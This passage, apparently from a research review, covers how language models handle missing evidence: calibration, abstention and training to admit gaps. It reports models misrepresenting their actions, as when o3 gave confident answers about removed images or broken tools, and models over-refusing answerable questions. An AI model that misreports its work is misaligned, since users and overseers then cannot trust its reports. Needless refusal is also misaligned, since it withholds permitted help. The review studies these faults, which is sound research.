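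Kraishan also compared reasoning versions of three models with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen and not reliable for DeepSeek. The study counted a fault as missed if the agent didn't mention it, which could put reasoning models at a disadvantage because they do much of their thinking before they write a visible reply.

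Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they stopped their agents from writing out their thoughts before each action. Kraishan's reasoning versions instead added a separate thinking phase before each reply. One of his three pairs compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with that phase on and off, while the models in each of the other two pairs also differed in training. Some written reasoning may help an agent question a result even if a longer thinking phase does not.

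Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference to detection of quiet faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The status line probably worked better for Sethi and colleagues because a model could see most of their failures by looking at the reply. To notice a quiet fault in Kraishan's tests, the model had to know roughly what the value should have been.

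Kraishan's measure of recovery covers only what the agent changed in the simulated system, such as a booking or a file. If an agent read a wrong price and told the user, the trial could still count as a full recovery. The measure compares the system's final state with that of a run without a fault. The two matched in 60.4% of trials after a quiet fault, compared with 63.3% for pairs of runs without faults, but this small difference may understate the damage quiet faults did.

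### Questions about images that are not there

Models can also answer when it should be obvious that an input is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asked the questions anyway. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, its reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

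In a similar test, the models had web-browsing tools that did not work. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5's as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses after an error message, but o3's rate suggests that their result does not hold for every model.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools or missing content and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The tests closely resembled that training, which may explain the large improvement. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, correct abstention rose only from 44% to 53%.

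The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) separates prompts with strict rules for the answer's format from more lenient ones.

| Test | GPT-5.1 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tools that return errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |

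For the missing-image tests, these figures measure how often the model attempted an answer. OpenAI had described the earlier 9% as a rate of deceptive responses, so the gap between GPT-5 and the worse-scoring GPT-5.1 may be smaller than it appears. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is a fairer comparison.

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts that demanded, for example, only an integer. GPT-5.2 followed the format when it should have said that the image was missing. Such a prompt does the opposite of the status line, because it leaves the model no permitted way to report a failure. A developer who needs a number could avoid this by also allowing a reply such as "NO IMAGE". But the strict format doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose by about 20 points with lenient rules. GPT-5.1 did equally well with strict and lenient rules.

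OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2's rate of deception in ordinary use was 1.6%, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. But an average over ordinary conversations can hide a problem that arises only when an image fails to reach the model. ChatGPT Enterprise users can run into this problem without knowing it, because the system drops images inside Word files and slide decks.

OpenAI has since put more weight on such averages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from conversations typical of ordinary use, and its safety tests include no figure for missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also forecasts misbehavior from simulated use. The GPT-5.4 card does report that, in a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less often than GPT-5.2 had. OpenAI lists this among the model's main weaknesses.

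## Whether confidence falls when evidence is missing

An answer from incomplete evidence does less harm if the model reports low confidence in it. If the contract assistant gave "60 days" only a 40% chance of being right, the employee would probably check before sending the notice. Software could use the number too, for example by withholding answers below a cutoff. But both safeguards work only if confidence falls about as much as accuracy does when a document is missing.

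### Reading and scoring confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to write a number, such as "90%", beside its answer. Researchers can also use the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer while writing it, though some commercial services don't reveal it. Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. These measures can disagree. For example, a model might write "90%" beside an answer it gives in only six out of ten runs.

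*Expected calibration error* measures how far a model is from being well calibrated. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

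The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately and counts the outcome as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Before averaging, a right answer given at 90% confidence contributes 0.01 to the Brier score and a wrong one 0.81. Zero is the best result for both the Brier score and calibration error. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.21 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0.

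### How an average hides the gaps

Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 questions, and a document is missing for 50 of them.

| Evidence | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 950 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A document missing | 50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.875 | 0.02 |

The system is off by 0.45 on every kind of question where a document is missing, but its overall calibration error of about 0.02 would look excellent. The Brier score is only slightly more revealing. If the system reports the same confidence for every answer within a row, the score rises from 0.09 without the gaps to about 0.11 with them.

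The developer would have to measure calibration separately for complete and incomplete evidence. This requires test questions where someone knows which document matters and can remove it.

Measuring confidence separately on questions with missing evidence shows where it is wrong, but not whether the model could have done better. If the 50 gaps are recognizable, a good model could report 0.40 for those questions. If they aren't, it can do no better than report 0.875 for all 1,000. Its overall calibration error would then be zero, but its confidence would still be 0.475 too high on the 50 questions with gaps.

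### Confidence with a search tool

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked four models 783 factual questions whose answers predated the models' training cutoffs, once without web search and once with up to two searches. The models reported a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Search made all four more accurate but worsened their calibration.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Calibration error without | Calibration error with | Most that overconfidence could cause with search |
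|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that overconfidence can't fully explain the calibration error with search, although Kale concludes that search made the models systematically overconfident. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so its calibration error would have been only about 0.09 even if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer. Any error above that must come from too little confidence in right answers or from a mistake in the calculation.

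The study is also inconsistent about GPT-5's accuracy without search. It reports 75.5%, but its breakdown of the answers shows that at least 418 of the 783 were wrong. The study is a reason to check calibration again after adding a search tool, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that search raises confidence, although they tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They compared it without tools, with instructions to use tools, and after reinforcement learning had taught it to use them. They looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong, where lower confidence is always better, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result.

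On two sets of factual questions, average confidence in these wrong answers was higher for the trained search agent than without tools, rising from 88% to 95% on one set and from 86% to 97% on the other. On three sets of mathematics problems, where the tool ran code, average confidence fell from about 97% to between 87% and 89%.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a web search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. They suggest that an agent treats having searched as a sign that it has researched the question properly, and mistakes passages that share words with the question for supporting evidence.

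This fits the earlier finding that models notice loud failures more often than quiet ones. But the experiment changed both the questions and the tools, and confidence on the mathematics questions started too high to rise much. Even the lower figures show overconfidence. On one set of competition problems, the agent with the code tool was right 18% of the time but averaged 87% confidence in its wrong answers.

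The team also tried to fix the problem through training, by rewarding search agents for accurate confidence as well as right answers. One version of the reward gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in the confidence. On one question set, this cut the 3B model's calibration error from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under that rule, an agent that reports 0% confidence earns the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by finding the right one. When the researchers changed the reward so that any right answer earned more than any wrong one, the calibration error fell only to 0.303, but accuracy held at 45.5%.

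### Less evidence, nearly the same confidence

A more direct test is to remove evidence and measure how confidence changes. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received up to 18 still frames from each video and then only 6, a cut of about 67%. Its average stated confidence fell by about 3%, from 0.832 to 0.804. The average token probability of its chosen answer, measured in separate runs with a simpler prompt, rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

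In one case, the question was how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. Given all the frames, the model correctly answered, with confidence 1.00, that the brown dog uses its paws. Given six frames, it chose a wrong answer with confidence 0.70.

With six frames instead of all of them, the model's confidence and accuracy both fell only slightly, and its error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames, so the small fall in confidence does not by itself support Ortiz's conclusion that the model can't detect when it lacks the answer. By these figures, the model was overconfident by about 7 percentage points on average with all the frames and about 8 with six.

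A cutoff on stated confidence also kept working after the frames were removed. At a cutoff of 0.71, the answer rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate among the answers stayed near 9%.

The token probabilities support Ortiz's argument more strongly. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, the model could not see the second half. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average token probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

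Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) ran a similar test on text in *From Evidence to Belief*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with a supporting passage, then cut about half of its sentences or replaced it with the passage for a different question. They measured confidence in all three ways described above. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence, followed by its accuracy.

| Evidence supplied | Science questions | Arithmetic problems |
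|---|---|---|
| The full passage | 0.986 / 0.915 | 0.991 / 0.970 |
| About half its sentences | 0.948 / 0.820 | 0.960 / 0.774 |
| A passage for another question | 0.861 / 0.700 | 0.890 / 0.195 |
| None | 0.925 / 0.730 | 0.924 / 0.240 |

Confidence fell when half the passage was missing, but by much less than accuracy. On the science questions, confidence fell by about 4 points and accuracy by about 10. On the arithmetic problems, confidence fell by 3 points and accuracy by 20.

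The arithmetic result is more dramatic, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of missing documents. The supporting passage was a worked solution, and the problem already contained all the necessary numbers, so a capable solver would not need the passage. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o answered 94% correctly without any evidence, and neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed much when half the passage was missing.

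GPT-4o reported lower confidence when given an irrelevant passage than when given no passage, so it does react to plainly useless evidence. But its confidence hardly changed when it was given half of a relevant passage, which is closer to the contract assistant's situation.

### When search improves confidence judgments

A result from climate science seems to suggest the opposite. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with the experts' confidence in them, from low to very high. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) hid the labels on 300 of these statements and asked models to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% of the time with it.

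More reasoning did not produce a comparable gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 41.7% of the statements correctly with no reasoning and 45.0% at its best reasoning setting, but only 35.7% when allowed to reason somewhat longer. It also increasingly overestimated the experts' confidence as it reasoned more. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than thinking time.

In their test, the models had to report how sure the experts were, which is a fact that a search can find. This is different from calibration in the sense used so far. A model could correctly answer "low confidence" while being 99% sure that this was the label, and its correct answer wouldn't show whether that 99% was justified.

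The search may also have found the labels themselves. The IPCC prints each label in parentheses right after the statement, so a page containing the statement would probably contain the answer too. Lacombe and colleagues prefer the explanation that the models judged the scientific evidence better once they had read it, but the study does not separate the two possibilities. Either way, the needed text was available, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when it is missing.

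Forecasting is a fairer counterexample, because nobody can look up an outcome that has not happened yet. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models estimate the probability of 150 events at five points in time, with and without search. The events came from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, and the search tool returned only pages from before the date of each forecast.

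The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price, on a scale where 0 means as good as the market and negative values mean worse. Search improved the overall result for all ten models. But it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, and sometimes much worse on particular subjects. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, scoring −0.005, but scored −0.484 with it.

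A better Brier score does not rule out overconfidence, though. The score can improve because a model has learned something useful, even if the model then becomes too sure of it. Separating the two effects would require comparing confidence with accuracy separately for searches that found useful pages and searches that did not.

### From confidence to abstention

If a model abstains when its confidence is low, it will keep answering while its confidence stays high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether low confidence leads a model to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four choices and recorded the token probability of its answer, rescaled so that such probabilities matched accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth choice.

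GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, by about 12 points for each additional 10 points of confidence.

In the example of 1,000 questions, a model that followed GPT-4o's curve would abstain about 34% of the time at a confidence of 0.90 and about 40% of the time at 0.85, so the missing document would hardly change how often it abstained. If its confidence had fallen to 0.40 along with its accuracy, it would abstain about 86% of the time.

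To show that low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining with its activity on questions where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% over the same range, as it attempted more questions it was likely to get wrong.

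The pattern partly reflected how much probability the model already gave to abstaining, so it is less surprising that adding the pattern changed how often the model abstained. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the abstain option, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. All the questions had a right answer among the choices and came without documents, so the experiment tested doubt about memory. It doesn't show that a missing document would produce that doubt.

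The wording of the prompt also affected how often a model abstained. In a further test, the team told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team then generated 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the team used the one that produced the highest abstention rate.

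Other text in the conversation can change how often a model abstains just as much, even when the evidence stays the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four models had given from memory. They then asked each model the same question again with a fixed set of passages and, in most runs, its own wrong answer as a hint. Averaged over all the hints, how often a model abstained depended on both the passages and the model.

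| Model | Related passages without the answer | Part of the evidence, without the answer | Passages containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the models clearly responded to missing evidence. They also abstained less when they had part of the evidence but not the answer. This may be partly justified, because partial evidence can support a reasonable inference.

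The wording of the hint changed these rates. When an earlier assistant reply in the conversation stated the wrong answer as fact, Gemma's abstention on the related passages fell by 31.9 percentage points compared with no hint. It gave the hinted answer in 160 of 383 cases where it had abstained without the hint. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the hint.

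The rise does not necessarily mean the models became more careful about the evidence. The user's message asked them to confirm a claim, and Pagadala and colleagues note that their scoring may have counted a refusal to confirm it as an abstention. For search agents, the effect of the assistant's own earlier statement is more worrying, because they often begin with a guess. Stating that guess firmly could make an agent less likely to abstain later, even if it has found nothing to support it.

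### Training models to discount unhelpful passages

Joren and colleagues dealt with unreliable confidence by adding a separate judgment of whether the context was sufficient. Other researchers have tried to train the confidence itself. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were badly calibrated in ordinary RAG. With three retrieved passages per question, each model's average calibration error was above 0.4.

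In controlled tests on two of the models, the researchers put two unhelpful passages next to one that contained the answer. Average confidence rose, even when the added passages had nothing to do with the question. Kim and colleagues had found that an unrelated passage lowered confidence when it was the only passage given. Together, the results suggest that irrelevant text inflates confidence most when it appears alongside relevant text, as it usually does in search results.

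NOVA trains models to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on memory if the passages conflict or none of them helps. To make training examples, Liu and colleagues had each model judge every passage, then the whole set, and then give an answer and its confidence in that answer. They sampled several responses to each question and discarded those in which the model misjudged the passages. They then kept the remaining response whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. About 2,000 examples were enough for the training.

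| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.344 |

The error fell by 0.109 on average, and accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models. Training on the answers and confidence figures without the judgments about passages worked less well and made calibration worse for the two DeepSeek models, so practice in judging passages seems to matter. But the error stayed above 0.25 for all four models, a level that Liu and colleagues describe as unsatisfactory.

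NOVA also calls for the model to answer from memory when no passage helps, with as much confidence as its memory deserves. This suits trivia, but if the question were about a private contract, the model would guess the notice period, ideally with very low confidence. An abstention would serve the employee better.

### Training on the same problem with different evidence

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) train models to adjust their confidence as the evidence for a single problem changes. They call the evidence available at a given moment an *evidence state*, and they want a model's confidence to rise and fall by as much as its chance of answering correctly does.

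Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence falls when evidence is missing. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time with all the evidence and 10% of the time with one paragraph missing. If the two cases are equally common, a model that reports 50% confidence in both is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is useless for deciding whether to keep searching. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of a confidence splits into the error in a problem's average, which is zero in this example, and the failure to follow changes within the problem, which is 0.16.

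Their method, SuffiCE, works as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and create several versions, each with different pieces of the evidence.
2. Have the model answer each version ten times, and record the share of right answers.
3. Show the model each version again and ask whether it has enough information to answer or should seek more. Its confidence is the probability it gives to answering.
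4. Train the model until that probability matches the recorded share.

The researchers tested four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and one set of questions that each need three linked facts. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with confidence before training. Rescaling the untrained confidence also helped, but SuffiCE still scored 5% to 28% better.

Training made the model less confident on linked questions when the last piece of evidence was missing. A linked question might ask who is mayor of the city where a company's founder was born, which requires identifying the founder, then the birthplace, then the mayor. Given the paragraphs for the first two steps but not the last, the model had a confidence of 0.71 before training, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence was 0.16. Its confidence now stayed low until it had the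 paragraph that settled the question, whereas before training it had risen with each new paragraph.

The improvement was less complete in a medical case about a newborn with a blocked bowel. From the history alone, the model named the right disease in two of ten attempts, and its confidence was 0.96 before training and 0.50 after. With an X-ray added, it was right in four of ten attempts, and its confidence after training was 0.51. Once it also had the biopsy, which confirms the disease, it was right every time, and its confidence after training was 0.97. The model had learned which test was decisive, but it was still overconfident without it.

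When Li and colleagues trained one of the models only on complete versions of the problems, it did worse on every measure and every dataset than when its training included incomplete ones, even with the same number of training steps. They also trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to predict how often the larger Kimi K2.6 would be right, and its Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi's own estimates. A company could therefore use a second model to check whether the evidence is enough, without retraining the model that writes the answers.

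Each dataset needed only 140 to 200 training problems, so a company might build its own from contracts whose amendments it has, by removing the amendments from some copies. A model could learn from these that a letter mentioning "the notice period as amended" calls for low confidence. But if a termination clause looks complete, the model could learn only how often such clauses were missing an amendment in the training set. That rate would be right for the live system only if amendments were missing about as often there.

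## Why models fill gaps, and training them to say so

A model may answer from incomplete evidence because it doesn't detect the gap, because its training rewarded guessing, or because it mistakes a related passage for support. The remedy depends on the cause. Visibly marking where text is missing would help a model that overlooks gaps, but it would do little for one that detects them and guesses anyway.

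### Finding the missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two texts.

The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of lines it listed that were missing. Copying out the whole document would therefore score about 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, scoring 95.4% on number sequences but 30.9% on code changes. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%, and the small model Mixtral 8x7B averaged 14.7%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

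Spotting added text was much easier. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same three models also improved when a placeholder marked each deletion:

| Model | No mark | Ten underscores | The words "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
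| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to different parts of its input as it processes each word. When a line is deleted, the model has nothing there to give weight to unless a placeholder marks the gap.

The experiments fit this account but don't establish it. Placeholders also show where the deletions are and how many there are, which would help any reader. Lines from *Harry Potter* would stand out in a poem even to someone who never compared the two copies. Two models scored above 95% on number sequences without placeholders, so attention doesn't make it impossible to detect deletions. A model with ordinary attention that did well on all three kinds of document would be strong evidence against the account.

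Trouble noticing that material is missing also can't explain every filled gap, because the models in Mohammadi's pilot nearly stopped filling gaps once the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to say when material was missing. The contract assistant's case is different because it never receives a complete list of documents to compare with its context.

### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If the model's chance of being right is c, then:

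expected score of answering = c − k(1 − c)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero, which means when the model's confidence c is greater than k / (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. The knowledge-gap canary test uses a penalty of 4, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know".

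If the contract assistant gives "60 days" a 70% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.7 points on average when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4 points, answering is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 points on average, so the assistant should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold in the question, along with the matching penalty for a wrong answer. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. (They give 2 as the penalty for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Most tests don't do this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining when a search fails.

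Kalai and colleagues argue that the false details start earlier, in the base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

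If the incentive argument is right, training a model on right answers alone should make it abstain less. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *BAPO* by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, a search agent that other researchers had built from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. (Search-R1, another such agent, likewise earned nothing for replying "unknown".) Qwen2.5-7B and ReSearch were both told to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. The abstention rate fell from 18.75% for the original model to 3.65% for ReSearch, while accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%.

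Some of that fall was justified, because the trained model could solve more questions. But by these figures, it gave about 8 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, on a test of only 80 questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on k, the penalty for a wrong answer. The trained model scores higher if k is 1 and lower if k is 4.

### Related passages and unrelated ones

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested whether a passage that lacks the answer does more harm when it is on the right subject. They gave three models one passage per question. It was either relevant, "distracting" (similar to the question but without support for the answer), or random, meaning that it came from a search for a different question. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions that it could not answer from memory:

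| Passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

The model gave a wrong answer about 13 times as often with a distracting passage as with a random one, although neither kind supports the correct answer. Some of the difference may be due to passages that actively mislead, which the definition of "distracting" allows.

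Yeh and Li also looked at the models' *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. In plots of these states for Llama 4, prompts with random passages separated from the others about halfway through the model's layers. Prompts with relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until much later and still overlapped at the end. This fits the idea that models easily recognize a passage on the wrong subject but have trouble recognizing when one on the right subject lacks the answer.

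Results from the base version of Gemma complicate the claim that later training teaches models to guess. On the same questions, it answered wrongly 72.4% of the time with a distracting passage and 65.4% with a random one. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, made it abstain far more often, perhaps too often. When given a random passage, the tuned model abstained on 97.6% of the questions it could answer from memory, while the base model correctly answered 89.4% of its own set of such questions.

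### Do models know that evidence is missing?

If a model's hidden states differ depending on whether the evidence is sufficient, software might detect a gap even when the model's answer doesn't mention it. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, built a test for this from 2,391 questions. They replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and made three sets of five documents for each question. One set contained the answer, one lacked it, and one contained two conflicting answers.

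They then trained a logistic regression to identify the version from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Across the 16 models they tested, the classifier was right 69% to 91% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B it reached 91%, while the best of four prompts telling the model to refuse or report a conflict reached only 34%.

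The comparison favors the classifier, which makes it less certain that the models detected the missing evidence and answered anyway. The classifier was trained on about 5,000 labeled examples, and the prompted models got none. Most models also had only 64 tokens for their reply, and the scoring checked for a set phrase. The one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, could write up to 1,024 tokens, and with its best prompt it matched the classifier at 82%.

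For silent gaps, the results for each version matter more than overall accuracy. When the answer was missing, OLMo 3.1 32B correctly refused 97% of the time on average across the four prompts, and gpt-oss-20b did so 94% of the time. The classifier's rate was 93% for both models. Its advantage on these models came from the other versions. For instance, prompted OLMo handled only 41% of the answerable cases correctly, compared with 86% for the classifier. So both models could already act on missing evidence when told to, and OLMo's main fault was refusing too often.

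A classifier trained on hidden states could also succeed by picking up the wording of the questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that in SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a simple count of the words in each question predicts fairly well whether it is answerable. Huq and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using each question in all three versions, and a classifier given only the words was right just 36% of the time. They also report that altering the hidden states changed how the models responded, so the signal seems to affect behavior.

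*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests instead that a model that should abstain is often answering a different question from the one it was asked. The agent that added up half of a revenue file fits, since its total was right for the rows it had. If this is the usual cause, asking the model how confident it is would not help much, because it could be rightly confident in its answer to the wrong question.

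### Paying a model to abstain

If rewarding right answers teaches a model to guess, an obvious remedy is to reward abstention too, but it is hard to choose how much. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for replying "not enough information". Even when the abstention reward was only 0.05, an agent that had not yet learned to search abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

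The training method probably explains why small rewards have such a large effect. It compares 16 attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards. If every attempt at an answer fails, the rescaling gives an abstention the same advantage whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. An agent that has not yet learned to search well fails often, so it quickly learns to give up.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the reward separately for each question:

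1. Measure how often a version of the agent trained without abstention gets the question right. Call this p, and raise it to 0.05 if it is lower.
2. Raise p to the power γ (gamma), a number up to 1 that the researchers call the "courage" factor.
3. Set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p^γ.
4. During training, lower the reward if the agent is abstaining more than expected, and raise it if the agent is abstaining less.

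Suppose the agent gets a question right 30% of the time. If γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.70 and answering earns 0.30 on average, so the agent should abstain. If γ is 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.21, so the agent should answer. Leaving aside the fourth step, the agent should answer when its chance of success is above 50% if γ is 1, or above about 25% if γ is 0.2.

The team first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. They then trained it further by having it answer 5,000 questions that needed several linked facts, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. They left out questions that the agent always or never got right. The table shows their average results on three question sets, converted to counts per 1,000 questions.

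| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |
| Set per question, γ = 1 | 458 | 159 | 383 |

With γ at 0.2, the agent lost 23 right answers and avoided 157 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.15 times as much harm as a right one does good. Raising γ from 0.2 to 1 lost another 71 right answers and avoided another 120 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the ratio of harm to good is above about 0.6. The fixed reward gave about as many wrong answers as a γ of 0.2, but 41 fewer right ones.

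One run shows the behavior the team wanted. The agent needed the total length of Nanjing's highways in miles, but the Wikipedia passages included only the number of highways and their length per 100 square kilometers. It considered answering 338 kilometers, noted that no passage included that figure, and replied "not enough information".

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked much less predictably. When they made up 30% of the questions, an agent that had first learned to search abstained only 1.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for one that had not.

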